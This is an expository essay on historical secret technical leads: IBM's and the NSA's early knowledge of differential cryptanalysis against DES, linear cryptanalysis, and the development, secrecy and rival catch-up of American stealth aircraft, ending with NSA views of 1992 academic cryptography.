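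The attacker cannot be sure of the output difference. In this example the S-box turns 000100 into 1101 and 110000 into 1111, so the outputs differ by 0010. A different key would have produced another pair of inputs with the same difference, and their outputs might have differed differently. Exactly 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) tabulates the counts for each output difference.

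| Output difference | Input pairs that produce it, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 8 |
| 0111 | 6 |
| 0001 | 4 |
| 1101 | 4 |
| 0011 | 3 |
| 1000 | 3 |
| 1111 | 3 |
| 0100 | 1 |
| The other eight differences | 0 |

Half of the sixteen possible output differences never occur, and 0010 occurs for 8 of the 32 pairs. If the S-box spread differences evenly, each would occur for two pairs. An attacker who always predicts 0010 is right a quarter of the time, whatever the key is.

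An attacker can use the same unevenness to find key bits. Suppose he knows the message bits and learns that the output difference was 0100. Only one pair of inputs produces that difference, so the S-box must have received one of those two values. Comparing them with the message bits leaves two of the 64 possible values for the six key bits. An output difference of 0010 would leave sixteen, and he would need more message pairs to narrow them down.

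### Following a difference through sixteen rounds

The attacker sees only the messages and their ciphertexts, so he has to predict the differences inside the cipher. Outside the S-boxes this is easy, because the shuffle moves a difference to known positions and XOR combines differences in a known way. For each S-box he picks a likely output difference. Coppersmith calls the resulting round-by-round list of expected differences a probable pattern.

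An S-box is active if its two inputs differ. An inactive S-box receives the same input twice and so gives the same output, which leaves the probability of the whole pattern unchanged. Each active S-box lowers that probability. If a pattern has ten active S-boxes and each behaves as predicted a quarter of the time, the whole pattern holds for about one message pair in a million. This multiplication treats the S-boxes as independent. Coppersmith acknowledged that they are not, but said the error makes no material difference.

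The attacker then obtains encryptions of a huge number of message pairs, all with the same starting difference. When a pair's ciphertexts differ as expected under the pattern, that pair has probably followed it, and the attacker can use the pair to work out key bits. Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack because the attacker needs someone who holds the key to encrypt messages he has chosen.

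In the best pattern for DES, three neighboring S-boxes are active in every second round and none are active in the rounds between. All three must give the same output for both messages. The individual probabilities are 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir later found ways around the first and last rounds, so the pattern has to hold for only twelve rounds, six of them active. The probability that it holds through all six is about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, so the attack needs roughly 2⁴⁷ chosen messages.

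In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) describe what they say is the first published attack to break full DES with less work than trying the keys. The attack needs the ciphertexts of 2⁴⁷ plaintexts chosen by the attacker, whereas DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, 512 times as many. Once the attacker has the ciphertexts, a simple test discards more than 99.9% of them, and finding the key from the rest takes only about 2³⁷ steps.

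The attack is nevertheless less practical than a comparison of 2⁴⁷ with 2⁵⁶ suggests. A codebreaker can try keys on as many of his own machines as he can afford, but the victim's machine has to encrypt the chosen messages, which come to more than a million gigabytes. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) mentions chips under development in 1987 that could perform 512,000 encryptions a second, and one of those would need almost nine years to encrypt them all. But in 1993 Michael Wiener designed a machine that would cost $1 million and find a DES key by trial in 3.5 hours on average. In practice, the short key was a much greater weakness than anything in the S-boxes.

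### How the designers resisted the attack

Coppersmith's 1994 paper lists the rules the IBM team followed. One rule, which applies to the table above, is that for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs may share an output difference. An active S-box therefore produces the predicted output difference at most a quarter of the time, and a pattern with *n* active S-boxes has a probability of at most (1/4)ⁿ.

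Most of the other rules make *n* large. If two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. The shuffle then sends the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next round. Small differences therefore spread quickly, and Coppersmith showed that nearly every pattern averages at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round. Over sixteen rounds that means at least 26, and (1/4)²⁶ is about 1 in 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

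The exception is the pattern with three neighboring S-boxes, which averages only 1.5 per round. This pattern is possible because neighboring S-boxes share input bits. If only one S-box is active, its inputs can differ only in the two middle bits, which it does not share, and the rules guarantee that its outputs differ. Another rule guarantees that if two neighbors are active, at least one has different outputs. But with three neighbors, all the outputs can match. The difference then disappears for a round, and that round does not lower the attacker's chance of success.

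The designers could not rule this pattern out, so they chose and arranged the S-boxes to make it as unlikely as they could. The limit of one quarter per S-box would have allowed the pattern a probability of 1 in 64 in each active round, but they reduced the probability to 1 in 234. Over six active rounds, that raises the number of messages an attacker needs from about 2³⁶ to about 2⁴⁷, a factor of more than 2,000. Biham and Shamir used this pattern against DES in the 1990s. It is hard to see how the designers could have singled it out without knowing the attack.

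### Why outsiders suspected a trap door

The NBS published the S-box tables in 1975 without saying where the numbers came from. According to Schneier, IBM said the tables were the result of 17 man-years of intensive cryptanalysis. The NSA said only that parts of the design were "sensitive". Critics feared that the NSA had planted a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let it read messages without the key.

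Two outside teams, from Bell Laboratories and a company called Lexar, examined the S-boxes in the mid-1970s. According to Schneier, neither found a weakness, but both found features they could not explain. The S-boxes looked more linear than randomly chosen ones should. The Bell team said they might contain trap doors. Lexar concluded that some of the structures were undoubtedly meant to strengthen the cipher, while others seemed to weaken it. It also warned that people readily see patterns in random data. Lexar was right about the strengthening, but it could not identify the attack those structures were designed to stop.

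Some of the rules had been public for years before academics worked out what attack they defended against. Coppersmith credits a Stanford group that included Diffie and Hellman with working out several of them from the tables in 1976, and the NSA revealed several at an NBS workshop in 1977. The list of known rules that Biham and Shamir reprinted in 1990 includes three about what must happen when two inputs differ in a particular way, and comparing two inputs is the central idea of differential cryptanalysis. The list omits the limit of 8 pairs in 32 and the rule about three neighboring S-boxes, which would have pointed much more directly to the attack.

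The critics had a stronger case about the length of the key. Schneier says that IBM's original submission had a 112-bit key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in an article for Stanford University's magazine, starts from a 64-bit key. He reports, citing an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key to 48 bits and that the two compromised on 56. A 56-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 48-bit one.

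In a 1979 speech, Admiral Inman, then director of the NSA, called the charge that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs considers this misleading at best. Inman later told him that the NSA had wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country making a dedicated effort to break it. This would explain why the agency wanted strong S-boxes and a short key. Anyone clever enough to find a mathematical shortcut might be able to use it, but in the 1970s only an organization with a lot of money could build a machine to search 2⁵⁶ keys.

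### How the open field caught up

The first public signs of the attack appeared in work on FEAL, a cipher designed at the Japanese company NTT. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of FEAL by comparing the encryptions of two related messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who worked in Israel, began their own investigation that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES reduced to eight rounds, but did not explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in a 1990 paper on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon after.

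Biham and Shamir's July 1990 report gave how much work it took to break DES with different numbers of rounds. Breaking eight rounds took less than two minutes on a personal computer. Fifteen rounds took about 2⁵² steps, which is less work than trying every key, and the full sixteen took 2⁵⁸, which is slightly more. They needed another two years to find an improvement that reduced the figure for the full cipher to 2⁴⁷.

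Biham and Shamir also tried altering DES, and nearly every alteration made it weaker. Reordering the eight S-boxes could make the full cipher breakable in about 2⁴⁶ steps. Random S-boxes made it very easy to break, and changing a single entry in one of the original S-boxes could weaken DES. A designer who did not know about the attack would have been very unlikely to choose one of the few arrangements that resist it so well.

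People drew that conclusion at once. On 17 August 1990, the programmer John Gilmore reported on the conference where Shamir had presented the work. In *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* (Gilmore 1990), he inferred that the designers had known about this attack or this class of attacks. He pointed to the S-boxes and to the number of rounds, since the attack was faster than trying every key against fifteen rounds but not against sixteen. The S-boxes are the better evidence, because Coppersmith never gave a reason for choosing sixteen rounds, and the improved attack of 1992 was faster than trying every key even against sixteen.

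Gilmore also argued that a 128-bit key would have made DES no safer, because differential cryptanalysis would take the same amount of work whatever the key length. His argument holds only for an attacker who can get the victim to encrypt an enormous number of chosen messages. Anyone else has to search for the key, and a longer key would have made that search far harder.

Designers who lacked this knowledge produced ciphers that were easier to break. Biham and Shamir could break the eight-round version of FEAL with fewer than 2,000 ciphertexts, though its makers had described it as better than DES in several respects. They broke GDES, a faster variant of DES, with six. Lucifer, IBM's earlier cipher, took fewer than 60 ciphertexts to break when reduced to eight rounds, while DES reduced to eight rounds took 15,000, chosen from a pool of 50,000. This suggests that IBM designed Lucifer before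 it knew about the attack, or at least before it knew how to resist it.

Shortly before Biham and Shamir sent their 1993 book to the publisher, Coppersmith told them that his team had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept it secret for eighteen years for national security reasons. He decided to disclose this because they had found and published the attack themselves. His own paper, which included the design rules, appeared in May 1994.

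Measured from 1974, the rediscovery gap is sixteen years if it ends with the 1990 papers, or fourteen if den Boer's work on FEAL is close enough to count. The concealment period is eighteen years. Both could be somewhat longer, because Coppersmith wrote that the team knew of the attack "as early as 1974" and did not say when they first learned of it. IBM had almost no use lag as a defender, because it applied the knowledge to the cipher it was already designing. Nobody has disclosed whether the NSA used the attack to read other countries' messages. Nobody has disclosed when rival agencies found it either, so the rival gap is unknown.

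### What IBM knew and what the NSA knew

The dates above are IBM's. Coppersmith, who took part in the work, reported that the team called the method the "T attack". He also warned that he had strong opinions about DES, but the published S-boxes support his account. There is much less evidence about when the NSA learned of the attack.

It is fairly clear that the NSA asked IBM to keep quiet. Coppersmith wrote that after discussions with the agency "it was decided" that publishing the design criteria would reveal the attack and reduce America's advantage over other countries, but this wording leaves unclear who decided. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), a staff report on the NSA's part in DES, reports IBM's reply to critics who complained that it would not share the criteria. IBM said that the NSA's testing had brought out sensitive information and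 that the NSA had asked it not to discuss this publicly. This account of the request came from IBM itself, long before the company had any reason to take credit for differential cryptanalysis.

IBM's reply does not make clear who found the attack first. The NSA may have discovered it while testing the cipher and then told IBM. Or IBM may have already found it, with the NSA recognizing it and explaining why it was sensitive. Coppersmith did not claim that IBM was first, or say which member of the team had the idea.

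The sources also disagree about who designed the S-boxes. Coppersmith described them as IBM's work and the NSA as a source of technical advice. The Senate report found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but that IBM had invented the algorithm and made all the pertinent decisions. Dickie George, an NSA official who served on one of the teams that evaluated DES, gave a different account at a conference in 2011. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes him as saying, "We had to change the S-boxes". He said the agency did this so that the S-boxes would withstand practical attacks, changed nothing else, and added no trap door.

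These accounts may describe the same events from different sides. If the NSA rejected IBM's early S-boxes after testing them, and IBM then produced better ones, it would be fair to say both that the agency changed them, as George did, and that IBM designed them, as Coppersmith did. The NSA worked closely enough with IBM for this to have happened, since it gave Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM group, a security clearance and brought him in to work on the cipher with its own people. But this sequence of events is only a guess. George had spent a year piecing the story together from notes made at the time, and he admitted that the different teams' notes did not all agree.

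The NSA probably knew of the attack by the mid-1970s, since it discussed with IBM why publishing the design would reveal the attack. It may have known much earlier. George said that the agency then had close to a monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise, and that one of its goals in checking DES was to make sure no attack was faster than trying every key. That goal required knowing what attacks existed. But none of this shows when the NSA learned of the attack, and it could have learned of it from IBM.

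The declassified histories do not settle whether the NSA found differential cryptanalysis before IBM. The one that Corrigan-Gibbs cites covers the bargaining over key length and the quarrel with academics, but its released passages on DES do not mention the attack. A more promising document is Glenn Stahly's internal history of the agency's codebreaking mathematics from 1937 to 1987, which the NSA has released twice. Schneier (2025) notes in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"* that the newer version still has many redactions, though slightly fewer than the 2019 one. The redacted text may include the date the NSA found the attack, if it did so before IBM.

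The sixteen-year lead is therefore firmly documented only for IBM's research team, although people usually credit it to the NSA. The NSA shared that lead from whenever it and IBM first discussed the attack. The agency may have known about the attack earlier, but this is undocumented.

### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack on DES, called linear cryptanalysis. It exploits S-boxes that behave too much like a set of XOR equations. Suppose an attacker XORs a few of an S-box's input bits together, then does the same with a few of its output bits. In an ideal S-box the two results would match for half of all inputs. If they match much more or much less often, the attacker can chain such biases across the rounds, as differential cryptanalysis does with differences, and learn something about the key.

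Coppersmith acknowledged that the new attack was stronger than differential cryptanalysis. It needs about a tenth as much text, around 10¹⁴ bytes. It also works with any messages the attacker has in both plaintext and ciphertext, so the attacker does not have to choose them. Coppersmith still considered it impractical, because collecting that much material from one target would be harder than trying every key.

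One of the designers' rules was that no single output bit of an S-box could come too close to matching an XOR of input bits. Coppersmith wrote that this rule helped DES resist Matsui's attack, but that a stronger rule would also have covered XORs of several output bits. As far as he could remember, the team had no such rule.

The published tables support his recollection. In the fifth S-box, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, compared with 32 for an ideal S-box. An attacker who guesses that they differ is right 81% of the time. The weaker rule misses this bias because it applies to each output bit separately. A team that had known linear cryptanalysis as well as it knew the T attack would surely have checked for this bias.

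Coppersmith had refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew. The team may have known a stronger one, but it probably wasn't linear cryptanalysis, because they would likely have removed the bias in the fifth S-box if they had known about that attack. This reasoning is weaker for the NSA, which could have known about the bias and left it alone. If the NSA did not know, its lead of several years over public researchers in differential cryptanalysis did not extend to linear cryptanalysis.

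## Stealth aircraft

The theory behind stealth aircraft was public before the secret program began. A Soviet physicist published it in Moscow in 1962, and American engineers used it in the 1970s to design aircraft that radar could detect only at short range. The United States flew a prototype in 1977 and had a stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, in service in 1983, but did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988. No rival flew a comparable aircraft until 2010.

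The Pentagon wanted such an aircraft because radar-guided weapons had become very good at shooting down ordinary ones. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, the Skunk Works, wrote in his memoir that Israel lost 109 aircraft in 18 days during the 1973 war with Egypt and Syria, mostly to radar-guided missiles and guns whose crews had little training (passage reproduced in Greenspun 2016, *History of Stealth Aircraft*).

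### Radar cross-section and detection range

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. An object's radar cross-section measures how strong an echo it returns. It is the area, in square meters, of an imaginary target that would produce the same echo by scattering all incoming waves equally in all directions. The cross-section depends on the object's shape, material and angle to the radar as well as its size.

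The angle of a flat metal plate greatly affects its radar cross-section. A plate one meter square that directly faces a radar with a wavelength of three centimeters reflects the signal back like a mirror and has a cross-section of about 14,000 square meters. Tilting the plate by 30 degrees about one edge sends that reflection in another direction and reduces the cross-section to about one square meter or less.

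Detection range changes much more slowly than cross-section. Radar waves spread out on their way to the aircraft, so their strength falls with the square of the distance, and the echo weakens in the same way on its return. The echo's strength at the radar is therefore proportional to *σ*/*R*⁴, where *σ* is the cross-section and *R* is the distance. Since a radar needs a minimum echo strength to detect an aircraft, its maximum range is proportional to the fourth root of *σ*.

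Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16%. Cutting the cross-section 10,000-fold reduces the range to a tenth, so a radar that could detect an ordinary aircraft 200 miles away would detect the stealth aircraft at 20 miles. The area the radar covers shrinks to a hundredth, which opens wide gaps between stations.

In 1974, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program to cut an aircraft's radar signature 10,000-fold. The historian Peter Westwick describes the program in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He points out that an aircraft 10,000 times smaller than usual would be the size of a gnat. The designers had to keep the aircraft roughly the same size and get the reduction from its shape and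 materials.

### Ufimtsev's public theory

To choose a shape, designers had to calculate its radar cross-section. Physicists had exact solutions only for a few simple bodies, such as a sphere or an infinitely long wedge. For anything else they used approximations, such as physical optics. An incoming radar wave drives electric currents in an aircraft's metal skin, and those currents radiate the echo. Physical optics assumes that each patch of skin facing the radar carries the same current as it would in an endless flat sheet, and that patches in shadow carry none. This assumption works well in the middle of a large panel but poorly near an edge.

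Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet Defense Ministry radar institute, found a way to correct physical optics. *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962) divided the current into a "uniform" part, which physical optics already covers, and a "nonuniform" part, which is the extra current that arises mostly within about a wavelength of edges, bends and points.

If a body is large enough, the rest of it has little effect on how waves scatter close to an edge. Ufimtsev could therefore treat each edge as part of an infinitely long wedge, for which an exact solution existed. He subtracted the physical-optics answer from the exact one to find the edge's own contribution. An engineer could then estimate the total echo by adding up the contributions of all the surfaces and edges. Ufimtsev added a further correction for waves that traveled along the surface from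 one edge and scattered again at the next.

On an ordinary aircraft, surfaces that face the radar usually produce a much stronger echo than the edges do. Once designers have angled those surfaces away, much of the remaining echo comes from the edges, where physical optics is least reliable. To reduce a cross-section 10,000-fold, a designer therefore needs to calculate the edges' echo accurately.

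Ufimtsev published this work openly, starting with papers in 1957. Ufimtsev (2014) recalled in a lecture that he first proposed the name "physical theory of diffraction" at a Soviet symposium in 1962, the year his book came out. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971 and approved the translation for public release. Richelson (2013), introducing a collection of declassified documents on American stealth programs, wrote that the Soviet military had neither classified the work nor used it.

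Rich called Ufimtsev's work the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth. In his account, Denys Overholser, a Skunk Works mathematician, found it. The work was a book about thirteen years old by then, and its translation had been available for about four years, though Rich described it as a recently translated paper that was nine years old. Westwick agrees that the American teams saw the theory as a major breakthrough, but says this was especially true at Northrop, Lockheed's competitor.

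Rich's story also leaves out a lot of American work. The Air Force had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, notably at the University of Michigan and Ohio State. Ufimtsev followed the unclassified American journals and acknowledged in his book that others had published on similar problems at about the same time. American engineers might have reached a stealthy design without him, though probably with more trial and error.

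### From equations to the F-117

Lockheed and Northrop both had libraries of computer programs that calculated radar echoes. The programs treated an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes and added up their echoes. Flat panels suited this method because each panel points in only one direction and its straight edges resemble the edge of a wedge. Lockheed made its entire aircraft out of flat panels, or facets, and angled them to reflect radar waves away from the radar that sent them.

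In March 1976 a 38-foot wooden model of this shape, nicknamed the Hopeless Diamond, was tested at a radar range in New Mexico. Lockheed beat Northrop in the competition to build a prototype. According to Westwick, Lockheed's managers had put radar specialists in charge, over the objections of Skunk Works veterans who thought aerodynamics should determine the shape. Northrop had given aerodynamics more weight. Stealthy shapes often made an aircraft unstable, so computers had to make constant corrections to keep it flying. The research behind those flight controls was unclassified too.

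The Have Blue prototype first flew on 1 December 1977, twenty months after the contract. It was built partly to check whether the calculations correctly predicted how the aircraft would appear on radar in flight. Both prototypes crashed, the first in May 1978 and the second about a year later, but by then the program had met all its objectives (Ponder, *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*).

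The Air Force decided in December 1978 to develop a full-size version, the F-117. It first flew on 18 June 1981 and entered service on 26 October 1983. The use lag, counted from Have Blue's first flight, was almost six years.

Much of the F-117 was ordinary. According to Air Force Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990), it had the navigation system of a B-52 bomber, brakes of a type used on a business jet, and flight controls based on those of the F-16 fighter. In 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told a reporter that stealth involved no new fundamental law of science.

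The Pentagon had to hide the engineering, including how to combine the techniques and how well each one worked. Workers had to make the panels to unprecedented tolerances. The radar-absorbing coatings also changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, and a Lockheed shop-floor manager told Westwick that they behaved as if they had a metabolism.

### Secrecy in layers

The Pentagon kept some facts about stealth secret for longer than others. The program began at Confidential, the lowest level of classification. Westwick writes that the Pentagon moved it to the highest level in 1976. William Perry, who oversaw Pentagon research, said the decision to classify even the program's existence came in 1977.

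On 22 August 1980, Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept. In the transcript, Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), Perry listed what would stay secret: the techniques, how well each worked, and the characteristics, funding and schedules of particular aircraft. He confirmed that several vehicles had flown but did not describe them. The F-117 first flew ten months later.

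Brown said that leaks to the press had left him no choice. A reporter objected, suggesting that stealth had not been secret in March 1979, when stories about an invisible bomber appeared based on a statement the government itself had published. "Then why are you all here?" Brown replied. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane* dated the end of the secret to 1976 in its headline.

The announcement came less than three months before a presidential election, and Republicans accused the administration of giving away a secret to win votes. President Carter replied that it had revealed only the program's existence (Carter, 1980, *Perth Amboy, New Jersey Informal Exchange With, Reporters*). A House subcommittee later called the announcement "a serious mistake" that had seriously damaged national security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*.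 Carter's description was accurate about the F-117, because the Pentagon kept that aircraft hidden for another eight years. The Pentagon did not tell even the British government about it until late 1985.

| What the Pentagon concealed | Concealment began | Official disclosure | Concealment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it had flown stealth aircraft | Have Blue's first flight, 1 December 1977 | Brown's announcement, 22 August 1980 | 2 years 9 months |
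| That the F-117 existed | First flight, 18 June 1981 | Pentagon acknowledgement, 10 November 1988 | 7 years 5 months |
| What the F-117 looked like up close | First flight, 18 June 1981 | Public display, 21 April 1990 | 8 years 10 months |

Air Force Magazine said in 1990 that the Air Force had kept the F-117 secret for eleven years. That count starts with the December 1978 decision to develop the aircraft, so it includes the two and a half years before the first F-117 flew.

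Hiding the F-117 also limited its use. Crews trained only at night, and early on they often waited until an hour after sunset to start work. In 1986 the Air Force nearly sent F-117s to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal them. They first saw combat in the 1989 invasion of Panama, a year after the Pentagon acknowledged them.

### What outsiders knew

Outsiders were often right that secret aircraft existed but wrong about their design. In September 1980, NZPA's *U.S. tests first ‘invisible’ plane* correctly reported that Lockheed had built a prototype and had been testing it at a secret desert base in Nevada. But it also called the plane a bomber, said that Lockheed had used a Boeing design, and attributed the plane's invisibility to plastic. Theprototype, Have Blue, was a small Lockheed design that relied mainly on its shape for stealth.

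On 11 July 1986 an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, killing its pilot. The Air Force closed off the site and would not say what kind of aircraft had crashed, which encouraged the press to conclude that it was the stealth fighter. The crash suggested to the public that the aircraft was flying, but the accident report was so highly classified that few people even in government could read it.

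That same year the Testor company started selling a plastic model kit of the "F-19 Stealth Fighter". The name was a guess based on a gap in the numbering of American fighters between the F-18 and the F-20. The model had smooth, rounded surfaces, while the real aircraft had flat panels and sharp edges. A buyer would have learned that people believed a secret fighter existed, but nothing useful about how to build one.

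Estimates of size and cost were better. *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, written while the F-117 was still secret, reported at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters that probably cost $40 million to $50 million each. Air Force Magazine later gave the figures as 59 aircraft at $42.6 million each. A program of that size is hard to hide because it needs funding and many people. By 1990 the F-117's wing employed 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians.

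Government analysts without the right clearance sometimes knew no more than the press. A Top Secret intelligence estimate of August 1985 on how the Soviets might respond to stealth included an *Aviation Week* drawing of a stealth aircraft. Richelson notes that the drawing was very inaccurate.

Performance was even harder to guess. Westwick reports that published figures for the radar cross-section of the B-2, Northrop's stealth bomber then in development, ranged from 5 square meters to a millionth of a square meter. By the fourth-root rule, a radar that could detect an aircraft with the larger cross-section at 100 miles would detect one with the smaller at about 2 miles. Some of the errors may have been deliberate. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) relayed an *Aviation Week* report that the Pentagon and the CIA were spreading false information about 15 to 20 programs, including the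 stealth fighter and bomber. Time (1988) reported that when the Air Force released an official drawing of the B-2 that year, it deliberately masked several details, such as the position of the engine exhausts.

### How long rivals took

Russia's first stealth fighter, the Sukhoi T-50 (later produced as the Su-57), first flew in January 2010. China's first, the Chengdu J-20, flew a year later.

| Stage | United States | Russia | China |
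|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype's first flight | Have Blue, December 1977 | T-50, January 2010 (32 years later) | J-20, January 2011 (33 years later) |
| Entry into service | F-117, October 1983 | Su-57, December 2020 (37 years later) | J-20, 2017 (about 34 years later) |

The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* gives a gap of only 26 years because it compares the F-117's entry into service with the Russian prototype, which it dates to 2009. This understates the gap, since the Su-57 took almost eleven more years to enter service. The figures in the table also depend on treating the later fighters as equivalent to the F-117, but the fighters' actual cross-sections are secret, and either could be more or less stealthy than the F-117.

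American observers expected the Soviets to catch up much sooner. In 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted* reported a newsletter's claim that American satellites had photographed what some analysts believed was a Soviet stealth prototype. The CIA's *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988), quoted in The National Interest, warned that the Soviets "may be at the prototype stage". If there was a Soviet prototype, it never led to an aircraft in service.

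### Secrecy, cost and manufacturing skill

Secrecy cannot explain most of a gap this long. According to Westwick, the Soviets knew about the stealth program by 1975, within a year of the first studies, because they read American trade magazines. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction Applicable to a Future Stealth* (1984) judged from Soviet published papers that they also understood the theory about as well as the Americans did. Yet the agency was certain that the Soviets had no stealth program in the 1970s, and thought they had probably stepped up their research only in the early 1980s, in response to the obvious American interest.

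The Soviets may have waited because they did not know the idea worked. The Pentagon kept its test results secret until Brown's announcement, so secrecy could account for a delay of about five years, from 1975 to 1980. The Soviets also had less need for stealth. Brown estimated that they had probably spent over $100 billion on air defense, far more than the United States had, so a Soviet stealth aircraft would have had weaker defenses to evade.

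After 1980 the Soviets knew that stealth worked, and after April 1990 anyone could study photographs of the F-117's panels. The Gulf War of 1991 demonstrated the value of stealth, since Iraq's radar-based defenses did not shoot down any F-117s. Russia still took almost twenty more years to fly a stealth fighter. The general approach was visible during that time, but secrecy still mattered because the United States did not publish its coatings or its design programs.

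Westwick puts more weight on manufacturing. He cites a boast by Kelly Johnson, Rich's predecessor at the Skunk Works, that the Soviets could not have copied Lockheed's SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium as Lockheed did. The CIA's 1984 assessment is better evidence, since Johnson was praising his own company's work and the SR-71 was a different aircraft. The assessment found that Soviet radar-absorbing materials did not match the best American ones and that much of the progress in that area came from trial and error. A stolen document may not convey the skills engineers learn that way.

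The assessment also predicted that the Soviets would coat existing aircraft with such materials and cut their frontal cross-sections tenfold. By the fourth-root rule, that would have reduced detection range to 56% of the original. This reduction would have been useful in some battles, but it was much smaller than the F-117's.

Northrop's experience helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of skill and money. DARPA and the Air Force kept its designers strictly apart from Lockheed's. Northrop still began work on its own stealth aircraft in 1978, a surveillance prototype called Tacit Blue that had curved surfaces instead of facets. It flew in February 1982, just over four years after Have Blue's first flight. Northrop had advantages that no foreign rival had, including American suppliers, government test ranges, a Pentagon contract and its own radar group dating from the early 1960s.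 But it didn't have Lockheed's secrets, so not having them cannot explain a thirty-year delay.

The isolation was not perfect. Program managers liked a Lockheed proposal for a flying wing, an aircraft without a separate body, and hinted at it to Northrop. Northrop did not use the idea for Tacit Blue but used it for the B-2, whose contract it won in 1981.

Cost would have held rivals back even if they had known everything about the technology. The F-117 program cost $6.56 billion. The Air Force first priced a fleet of 132 B-2s at $36.6 billion, and Time reported in 1988 that the total could double. The Soviet collapse in 1991 stalled work on stealth and left Russia with far less to spend, so the Russian figure partly reflects an economic crisis. China was not affected by that crisis, but it started from further behind because in the 1980s it was much poorer and had a less advanced aircraft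 industry.

After the first night of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in March 1999, an American general told his commanders that the score was "F-117s 10, Yugoslav's 0". On 27 March, a Yugoslav crew shot down an F-117 with a Soviet-designed missile from the 1960s. A small radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect an aircraft but does not make it invisible. This F-117 had flown close enough to the missile battery for the crew to track it.

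The wreckage gave outsiders pieces of the structure and coating. Press reports later claimed that Russian and Chinese engineers had obtained some of them, but neither government has confirmed this. Neither country flew a stealth fighter for another eleven years. Any pieces they obtained could have helped them with materials, but they would still have had to design an aircraft and learn to manufacture it.

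### CSET's lessons for newer technologies

Westwick wrote his study to see what stealth could teach policymakers about newer technologies, including AI. He argues that major advances usually depend on decades of patient work in several fields, some of it abroad. The United States benefited from Ufimtsev's theory because it paid people to translate Soviet journals and books and because its engineers were willing to read them.

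In Westwick's account, secrecy added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 and put a barrier between the designers and the workers who had to build it. But it also kept auditors and most of Congress away from the early stealth program, which helped Lockheed work quickly. Westwick notes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had used secrecy in the same way. He endorses the advice of a 1982 National Academy of Sciences committee to "build high walls around narrow areas" and leave other research open.

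He also explains that the owner of a secret weapon may want adversaries to know about it, because a weapon they have never heard of cannot deter them. Brown said of stealth in 1980, "The potential already has the effect." The Soviets took the threat seriously enough to develop a theory of how stealth and precision weapons would change warfare, and American analysts learned from it. A government therefore has a reason to reveal that it has a capability, even while it hides how the capability works.

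Westwick is cautious about comparing stealth with AI because stealth had no commercial use and its developers were used to working for the military, whereas much of today's AI comes from commercial firms. He also says that AI depends less on precision manufacturing than some other new technologies do. If manufacturing skill was a main reason that rivals took three decades to match the F-117, they should need less time to copy a known AI method. AI relies on chips that very few companies can make, but developers can buy or rent them unless governments restrict the supply.

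## How far ahead the agencies were after 1990

The long leads in cryptography began in the early 1970s, when few people outside the intelligence agencies studied ciphers. By the 1990s, researchers at universities and companies in dozens of countries were studying them. Five later cases partly show what the agencies knew, and none shows a lead of much more than five years. The NSA's internal writing and the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 also give little evidence that the agency stayed decades ahead.

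### An NSA visitor at Eurocrypt

In May 1992 an NSA cryptographer attended Eurocrypt, an annual research conference, in Hungary. He reviewed nearly every talk for Cryptolog, an internal NSA newsletter. The agency has since declassified most of his report, and *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes its harshest remarks.

The visitor found almost nothing at the conference to interest the NSA, and called this "good news". He thought the scholarship was extremely good but that academics had moved far from the agency's concerns. By his account, nobody proposed a new cryptosystem or found a novel way to break an old one. He took other reading to the talks on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove that she knows a secret without revealing it, and ignored the speakers. He complained that academics worked on the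 wrong problems, but he did not say they were decades behind on the problems that mattered to the agency.

He knew some of the agencies' secrets. More than three years before GCHQ said so publicly, his report credited Cocks with inventing RSA and called this a "poorly kept secret". It also described differential cryptanalysis as "introduced outside" by Shamir, which implies that people inside the agencies already knew of it.

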